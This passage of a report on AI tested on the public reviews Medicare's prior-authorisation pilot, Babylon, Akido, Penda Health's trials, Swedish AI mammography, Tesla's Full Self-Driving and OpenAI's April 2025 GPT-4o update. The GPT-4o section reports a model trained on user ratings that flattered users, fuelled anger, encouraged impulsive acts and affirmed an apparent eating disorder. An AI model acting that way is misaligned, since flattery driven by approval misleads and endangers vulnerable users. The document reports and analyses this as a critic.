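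In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR. But on 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution from Ron Wyden, a Democrat who had requested the GAO decision. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reported that supporters of the repeal believed the pilot was delaying care for older people. The House bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

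CMS can discipline individual contractors, but its guide for them sets no level of error or delay at which the whole pilot must stop. The agency has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting several weeks for these could do far more harm than waiting that long for a steroid injection for back pain. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to put the ban into the bill that replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027.

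## AI triage and diagnosis, in commercial pilots and in controlled trials

In the Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to pay for a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. Other systems are used earlier, when a patient describes symptoms or a radiologist reads a scan, and an error can leave a heart attack or a cancer untreated. Some companies have built such tools into the health services they run and gradually expanded them, as Babylon did in London and Rwanda and Akido is doing in California. Researchers in Kenya and Sweden instead ran controlled trials, which compare patients whose clinicians have the tool with similar patients whose clinicians do not.

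### Babylon's symptom checker and its London patients

Babylon, a British company, offered an app with a symptom checker. This chatbot asked about a person's symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised on the next step, such as resting at home, seeing a GP (a family doctor) or going to hospital. Sorting patients by urgency in this way is called triage. A chatbot that is too cautious sends healthy people to busy doctors, and one that is not cautious enough may keep a seriously ill person at home.

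David Watkins, a hospital doctor, publicly posted examples of Babylon's chatbot missing signs of serious illness, including possible heart attacks. The company replied in 2020 that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its own doctors had found genuine errors in 20 of them. Watkins chose the cases himself, so these numbers do not give an error rate for ordinary users. In December 2020 Britain's medical device regulator wrote to tell him it shared his concerns.

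Babylon also ran GP at Hand, a London practice paid for by the National Health Service (NHS). Patients consulted a doctor by smartphone first and travelled to a clinic only if that did not solve the problem. To join, they had to leave their usual GP practice, according to the Health Foundation, a research charity. Digital Health reported that NHS England, which oversees the health service, formally objected to a large expansion, and that an independent evaluation followed.

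The evaluation, published in May 2019, found that 94% of patients were under 45. They were also healthier than patients at an average practice and "potentially more affluent", according to MobiHealthNews' *Third-party evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand looks at its impact*. Patients were satisfied, and there were signs that they received good care. They consulted doctors more often than people their age normally do, but the evaluators could not tell whether the app was meeting a real need or creating extra demand. Oliver (2019) noted in *Lessons from the Babylon Health saga* that they also used urgent care and the NHS telephone advice line more.

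In London, the people exposed to Babylon's service were mostly young, fairly healthy and free to go elsewhere. But other patients could lose out without using it. The NHS pays GP practices largely by how many patients they have, so if the healthiest patients leave, their old practices lose funding but keep the people who need the most care. Pulse Today, a magazine for GPs, reported the evaluators' warning that Babylon was not bearing the costs of patients with complex needs. The good results were also weak evidence of how the service would work for those patients, since few of them had joined.

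### What happened to Babylon's patients in Rwanda

Babylon's Rwandan service, Babyl, reached much poorer people. Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019) describes it as especially popular with the rural poor, who dialled a short code to join. A nurse triaged patients by telephone, and a doctor usually called within 15 minutes. One patient, Joyeuse Nyirasafari, who lived 115 km from the capital, was seeking medical help for the first time after three years with a dry cough.

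For its first few years, Babyl was therefore mainly a telephone service staffed by people. In 2020 Babylon signed a ten-year agreement with the government to digitise the health system, and in 2021 it announced that it would introduce its AI there later that year. Digital Health later reported the launch of an AI triage tool.

The best evidence about Babyl concerns its clinicians. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, describes a study that used standardised patients, who are trained to present the same symptoms each time. Babyl's clinicians asked 60% to 100% more questions about malaria and respiratory infections than clinicians who saw patients in person, even though Babyl's consultations were 30% shorter. This is a good argument for telephone medicine, but it does not show whether the AI triage was safe.

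Babylon's US business filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that Babyl then had 2.8 million users, about a fifth of Rwanda's population, while The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* gives 2.4 million. Babyl said at first that its clinicians were still working six days a week, but the service was winding down, with about seven years left on its agreement with the government. Another company bought the British business and kept its London practice going. The patients with the fewest alternatives lost their service because a foreign company ran out of money, a risk that no test of the software's accuracy would have predicted.

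### Akido's AI visits with homeless patients

Akido, formerly Akido Labs, runs clinics and street medicine teams. A medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient while the company's software, ScopeAI, listens and suggests questions. The software then drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of its reasons. A licensed clinician reviews every recommendation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* reports that the recommendations can include medication.

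The clinician's review is the main safeguard, but one clinician can oversee a team of assistants and may approve a diagnosis without ever having met the patient. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions even though they could see the images. The supervising clinician may have only the software's report.

Akido has used the system in homeless encampments in Kern County, California, in clinics in California and Rhode Island, and with ride-share drivers in New York. The company says the correct diagnosis is among the software's top three suggestions 99% of the time, according to Street Sheet's *Can AI Help Make Homeless Californians Healthier?* That figure does not measure how often the first suggestion is right, the treatment is suitable or patients recover.

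Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and her co-author, a doctor, objected to the programme's choice of patients. "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes," they argued. Other critics quoted in the same report say homeless patients need a human carer because they are so vulnerable.

In July 2026, Akido nevertheless announced that it was extending ScopeAI across 100 clinics, virtual care and field services that together serve a million patients (Pennic, 2026, *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*). Healthcare Innovation's *A growing Akido calls itself first AI-native health system in US* reported that the company dropped "Labs" from its name because it had moved past research and development. If each patient had one visit and the 99% figure held, the software's top three diagnoses would omit the right one for 10,000 patients.

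### When the alternative is no doctor

Akido's defence is that its teams can reach thousands of people who might otherwise see no doctor. On this view, critics should compare the AI with the care those people would actually get, not with an unhurried appointment that nobody is offering them. The argument is serious, and an example with invented numbers shows when it holds. Suppose 1,000 people live in encampments and 200 of them have an illness that needs treatment.

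| Invented figures | Doctor alone | Teams using AI |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 250 | 1,000 |
| Ill people seen | 50 | 200 |
| Ill people treated correctly | 45 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Healthy people treated needlessly | 4 (2%) | 40 (5%) |

The AI teams are less accurate than the doctor but treat 115 more ill people correctly, and almost anyone running a health service would choose them. But of the 50 ill people the doctor would have seen, 40 get the right treatment instead of 45, and another 36 healthy people receive treatment they do not need. The argument therefore justifies using the system only for people who would otherwise go without care. To replace a doctor's appointment in an ordinary clinic, the operator would have to show that the AI is at least as good as the doctor.

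Whether the AI teams would help more people than the doctor also depends on their error rates, which somebody has to measure. If the teams treated only 20% of ill people correctly, they would help fewer. A shortage of doctors makes measuring these rates more urgent, because patients with no other source of care cannot easily refuse the system or get a second opinion. The shortage is also partly a spending decision, because a city could use the money to hire more nurses and doctors.

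The shortage is much worse in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A Kenyan company could have made the same argument, but it chose to measure what its AI did.

### Penda Health's first study in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. During the visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a coloured mark in response, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means the model flagged no problem, yellow comes with advice, and red comes with a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

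Penda first audited 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool and found none unsafe, although by the rule of three up to 3% of that version's responses could have been. It then gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on almost 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results from the main part of the study, which came after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

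| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% range | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Ordinary care at these clinics was therefore far from safe, which supports the case for trying the tool. But the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately often on whether it contained an error.

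Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call. Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16 minutes compared with 13.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group. The patient in the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died during the first month, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. The model had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

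The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. That patient's clinician was in the comparison group, where AI Consult ran in the background without showing clinicians its output. The model had produced several red warnings about the patient. The reviewers judged that either death might have been prevented if the clinician had seen the warnings and acted on them.

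A shadow test can withhold a warning that turns out to be right. Penda had a reason to hide the warnings, since nobody yet knew whether they improved care. About 40% of visits in the comparison group also ended with the model still showing red for at least one part of the notes, so a clinician would have had to pick out the urgent cases. Still, a shadow test could let a supervisor step in when the software flags an immediate danger to life.

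OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, employed several of the researchers and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the results, but an independent replication was still worthwhile.

### A second trial, with patients' consent

The repeat trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days later and enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers again assigned clinicians at random, but this time they mainly wanted to know whether patients did better. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

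Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) calls this a 23% decrease in failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

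The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a dramatic benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The tool again improved the notes. It cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital, but reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such harm among 4,693 patients rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,600, if the reviewers would have recognised every case. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms.

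The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each woman's images. Radiologists are scarce, so researchers at Lund University tested whether AI could identify which images needed only one reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with the highest scores. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, but about nine in ten women in the AI group had no second reader.

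The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. This table's counts of cancers found at screening are calculated from their published percentages.

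| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who got a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The later cancers were the main measure, because they tend to be more aggressive and include tumours that the radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. In an earlier analysis, the AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

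AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number appearing later should have fallen by much more. Some were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those sooner can help. Others might never have caused trouble, so those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many belong to each group. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than Babylon or Akido has offered for its AI. A cancer charity, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial.

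### How a controlled trial protects participants

An ethics committee has to approve a trial before patients are exposed to it, and can require their consent. Whether it does can depend heavily on how the operator describes the test, as the two Kenyan studies show. One committee, run by the health charity Amref, reviewed both. In the first, Penda had already decided to give the tool to half its clinicians as a quality improvement, so the committee saw no need for consent beyond Penda's general form, which covered the use of patients' data. Patients who refused to sign it had their records left out of the analysis, but their clinicians could still use AI. In the second, patients were told that clinicians might use AI and were asked for written consent, and 322 declined.

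The Swedish trial enrolled women unless they objected. Invitation letters and text messages told them about the trial, and anyone who objected could say so at the appointment and still get standard screening, so women had a real choice. But the ethics authority waived written consent, and some women may not have read the letter.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult did not fall under its authority, so the second Kenyan trial relied on its own safety board. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Because clinicians made all the decisions, the researchers did not set a formal stopping rule based on how well the tool worked.

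The Swedish researchers did set a threshold of more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the AI group had 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, and the trial continued. But the threshold was low, since AI-supported reading could have found 40% fewer cancers than standard reading and still passed. The check also came late. The researchers planned it for when 80,000 women had enrolled, three-quarters of the final number, and enrolment had closed by the time they published the result. A radiologist read every image, and that was the women's day-to-day protection.

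A comparison group limits how many people a new tool can harm, and it corrects false impressions. Every clinician who answered Penda's survey said that AI Consult improved care, but neither study showed that patients recovered better. Without a comparison group, Penda would have had only the clinicians' favorable opinions to judge the tool by. Nobody outside the company would have learned about the disappointing result if it had not been published.

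*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at two Nigerian clinics that protected both groups of patients. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, so patients did not have to depend on either plan. The physician also judged the plans without knowing which had used AI. Because physicians treated every patient, the study cannot show whether AI changes patients' recovery. The design also requires physicians on site, which most such clinics lack.

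The second Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, and all the clinics belonged to one private urban company with unusually good quality checks. The Swedish researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they cannot say whether the software works equally well for all women. This matters because a 2024 study, cited by Street Sheet, found that AI was more likely to misdiagnose breast cancer in Black women than in white women.

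Under the US Belmont principles of research ethics, those who bear the risks of a study should also share in its benefits. This seems to be happening in Sweden, where many regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sjödin (2025) lists Skåne, where the trial took place, among the regions planning to introduce it. Women who took part can therefore expect AI-supported reading at later appointments.

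Penda also appears to have kept using the tool with its patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, told Michigan Public that in 2026 a yellow alert prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Mateen hopes to bring the tool to other health systems around the world, although the trial did not establish that it improves patients' recovery.

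## Driver assistance and chatbots released while still being tested

Governments, police forces and clinics often test AI on people who did not ask for it. Drivers and chatbot users choose the product themselves, sometimes after the company has told them it is unfinished. That choice matters because a customer who dislikes the risk can stop using the product more easily than someone who needs welfare can avoid a government system. But a car can hit people who never agreed to the test, and chatbot users cannot agree to the risk of a fault that the developer has not noticed.

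### What Tesla's customers agreed to

In October 2020 Tesla released a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets, to a limited number of employees and customers. Tesla warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", according to Tech Brew (2020), which also reported that the company was about to raise the price of FSD to $10,000. Chief executive Elon Musk described the first users as "expert and careful drivers" and promised a slow rollout, according to Axios. Some of these users soon posted videos in which their hands were not always on the wheel.

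By February 2023, 362,758 cars had the software or were waiting to install it. By October 2025 the number was about 2.9 million.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. The driver remains responsible for the car and must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Customers accept this before they first use the software, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). They therefore accept a risk to themselves and take on the job of protecting everyone else from the software's mistakes.

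People may not be good at monitoring a partly automated car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes in the United States but can only recommend changes. In comments on proposed federal rules, the NTSB (2021) warned that humans "generally perform poorly in the role of monitor" and become complacent when a system works reliably for a long time. It had investigated four crashes involving partly automated cars, three of them fatal, and found that all four drivers were distracted. The problem can get worse as the system improves, since a driver who has to step in once a month is less prepared than one who has to do so every ten minutes.

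The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator that can demand changes. In October 2021 it wrote to Tesla about reports that beta testers had signed agreements limiting what they could say about FSD (NHTSA, 2021). NHTSA relies on drivers' complaints to find defects, so it ordered Tesla to hand over the agreements. The letter did not establish that the agreements had silenced anyone, but if they had, people sharing the road with the testers would have lost one of their few protections.

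### Pedestrians and other drivers

In November 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit and killed her at high speed. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled in 2026, and the terms are not public.

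In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The person Uber had put behind the wheel to supervise the car was distracted. The NTSB found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. This broke no federal standard, because none required such systems. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests, and the NTSB criticised the state for not creating one afterwards. After the crash, Uber arranged for the Volvo's braking system to work alongside its own.

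Uber assigned someone to supervise its test car, but Tesla left supervision to its customers. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, objected that Tesla was testing on public roads "with limited oversight or reporting requirements", according to Tesla North's *Federal Agency Calls Out Tesla for Testing Autopilot on Public Roads* (2021). Later that year, his successor, Jennifer Homendy, complained that customers were testing FSD before Tesla had dealt with design shortcomings behind three earlier fatal crashes, PBS reported.

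A defender of the beta could reply that pedestrians never consented to learner or tired drivers either. If a driver with FSD is safer than the same driver without it, pedestrians gain from the test even though nobody asked them. This is a good argument, but it makes the fairness of the test depend on crash rates, which the public cannot yet check for FSD.

### What regulators have found about FSD

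NHTSA can push a carmaker to recall a defective product, but it usually has to investigate first. In early 2023 it told Tesla that FSD could break traffic laws in four situations, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled all 362,758 cars by sending them a software update. The test continued, and NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists new reports of cars going straight on from turn-only lanes, along with more dangerous behaviour.

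The table gives the main federal inquiries since then. None of them has ended in a finding that FSD is defective.

| What NHTSA is looking into | Evidence at the latest stage | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD does not notice that glare, fog or dust is impairing its cameras, or warns the driver too late | 9 crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD runs red lights or steers into oncoming lanes | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
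| Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones | A petition with links to three videos | NHTSA is deciding whether to grant the petition, which it opened in October 2026 |

The traffic-law inquiry bears directly on what customers agreed to. In some cases the car reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction. In others it moved into an oncoming lane with little warning. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to react, because they cannot supervise a manoeuvre that ends before they can respond. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

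The visibility inquiry began after Story's death. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. According to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026), the engineering analysis covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA has to complete it before seeking a recall.

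Fortune (2026) reports that in the past decade NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, and that people died in more than a dozen of those crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases from federal records.

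"Engaged" means that the system was on at the time of the crash or shortly before it, not that it caused the crash. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a person inside a house. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned on FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The person killed had no part in the driver's agreement with Tesla.

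### Why the safety figures do not settle the argument

Tesla's finance chief has reportedly claimed that a car using FSD is ten times as safe as one driven by a person. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, disputed such claims in a letter to NHTSA published by Markey's office (2026). Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, they objected that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The national figures include many milder crashes.

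Suppose that over some distance ordinary cars have 30 crashes that require towing, and airbags go off in 10 of them. Over the same distance, cars using FSD also have 10 airbag crashes. The two groups are equally safe by that measure, but comparing FSD's 10 airbag crashes with the ordinary cars' 30 towing crashes makes FSD look three times as safe. These numbers are invented, and the real distortion may be larger or smaller.

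The senators also noted that Teslas are newer than the average American car, and that newer cars have more safety features. They added that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the driver takes over after FSD makes a dangerous move and the car crashes eight seconds later, NHTSA's rule covers the crash but Tesla's statistics leave it out.

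Carmakers do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information.

Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving. In 2023, 40,901 people died on US roads, and Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or about 80 million miles for each death. By the rule of three, a system would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than this average. A system already involved in deaths would need more. Tesla's customers may well have driven far enough to produce good evidence, which makes the missing data harder to excuse. Even complete data could not show how safe the software is alone, because drivers correct it.

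That distinction matters more now that Tesla runs cars without drivers. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the cars comply with all applicable federal standards, and on the same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla reached that conclusion, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The school-zone petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) also covers these cars. Children in school zones have not agreed to the risk, and the cars have no driver who could brake for them.

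### The developers' case for learning from use

Chatbot developers argue that they have to release their products in steps because no laboratory test can anticipate everything users will do. OpenAI makes this case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it admits that its tests will not catch every problem and says that real use helps it find subtle ones, such as a change in tone. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to a copy of an OpenAI post kept by Longterm Wiki, and OpenAI could not have written a test for every subject they might bring up.

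Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and its own experts spend time talking to the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If the results are good, it can extend the new version to everyone.

This is a sensible way to limit harm if the company measures the right thing and leaves enough time between steps to notice a fault. OpenAI met neither condition in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

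### How users approved a harmful update

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

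The automated test results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy, which means excessive flattery and agreement, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

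| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account and called the launch "the wrong call" |

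OpenAI withdrew the update quickly once it recognised the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that before the withdrawal, one user tested ChatGPT by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT provided. Someone who was really ill could have received the same answer.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the update, so it could miss flattery, which people may like. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Clinicians at Penda Health also liked their AI tool, but researchers there separately checked whether patients got better.

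An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose OpenAI had tested the update on 10,000 users. By the company's later estimates, about 15 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the update gave dangerous answers to all 15 but pleased a few hundred others, its average rating would still rise.

People who had chosen to use ChatGPT had not chosen this version of it. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and the release notes lacked detail. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and in some cases to add an opt-in test phase, in which the first users would at least know that they were testing something.

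### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column applies its percentages to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users each week | Number among 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
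| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are uncertain because when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it. They show how many vulnerable people a small change to a popular chatbot can reach, but not that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people were in distress before they opened the app.

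OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, reduced unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. In deliberately hard test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version followed OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. In hard conversations about other mental health problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. The tests exaggerate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but people in distress had been using the weaker version for about two months while OpenAI worked on a better one.

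Some chatbot failures appear only in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down as a conversation goes on, and that its filters sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. A later OpenAI update is meant to recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. A test that rates one answer at a time would miss these risks. Because they include harm to others, chatbots, like cars, can endanger people who do not use them.

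KTNV reports that at least one family has sued over ChatGPT's alleged role in a boy's death. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail, but that does not prove that they failed in this case or that a failure led to the death. A settlement would not prove either claim. Story's daughter settled with Tesla without any public finding about what FSD had done wrong.

How much a user's choice counts also depends on what alternatives they have. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, which may be a cause or an effect of that use. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young users are not turning to AI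 because they have nobody else.

People who lack other help can use a chatbot at any hour without joining a waiting list, and OpenAI has added more referrals to crisis lines. But like Akido's homeless patients, they may find it hard to do without the tool or to get a second opinion.

### Releasing a model to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public straight away because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier ones. It first gave access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

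The reasoning is that an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and get it to everyone who runs the software. A head start gives the defender some of that time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports part of Anthropic's case. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

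The organisations Anthropic selected got protection first, and their customers could benefit without using the model themselves. Organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to check their own systems, however great their need. The public waited about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

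This order suits dangers that come from misuse, but it would have done little about the flattery in GPT-4o, because security teams looking for software flaws would not have used the model the way a lonely or distressed person does.

The head start also protects people only if someone repairs the flaws. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were marked as fixed, though the list may lag behind the repairs. People who use the software remain exposed until a repair is installed, and most of them have no way of knowing.

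## Whether the risk fell mostly on poorer and marginal groups

Welfare claimants and homeless patients had little money when they became subjects of AI tests, but Tesla buyers could afford a new car. The table compares the main tests on the same five questions.

| Test | Who was exposed | Who could refuse | Who gained, or hoped to | Who stopped it, or could | Who paid for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
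| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 current and former welfare recipients | Nobody | The government, through savings | The government, after legal advice and a court case | Recipients, then taxpayers |
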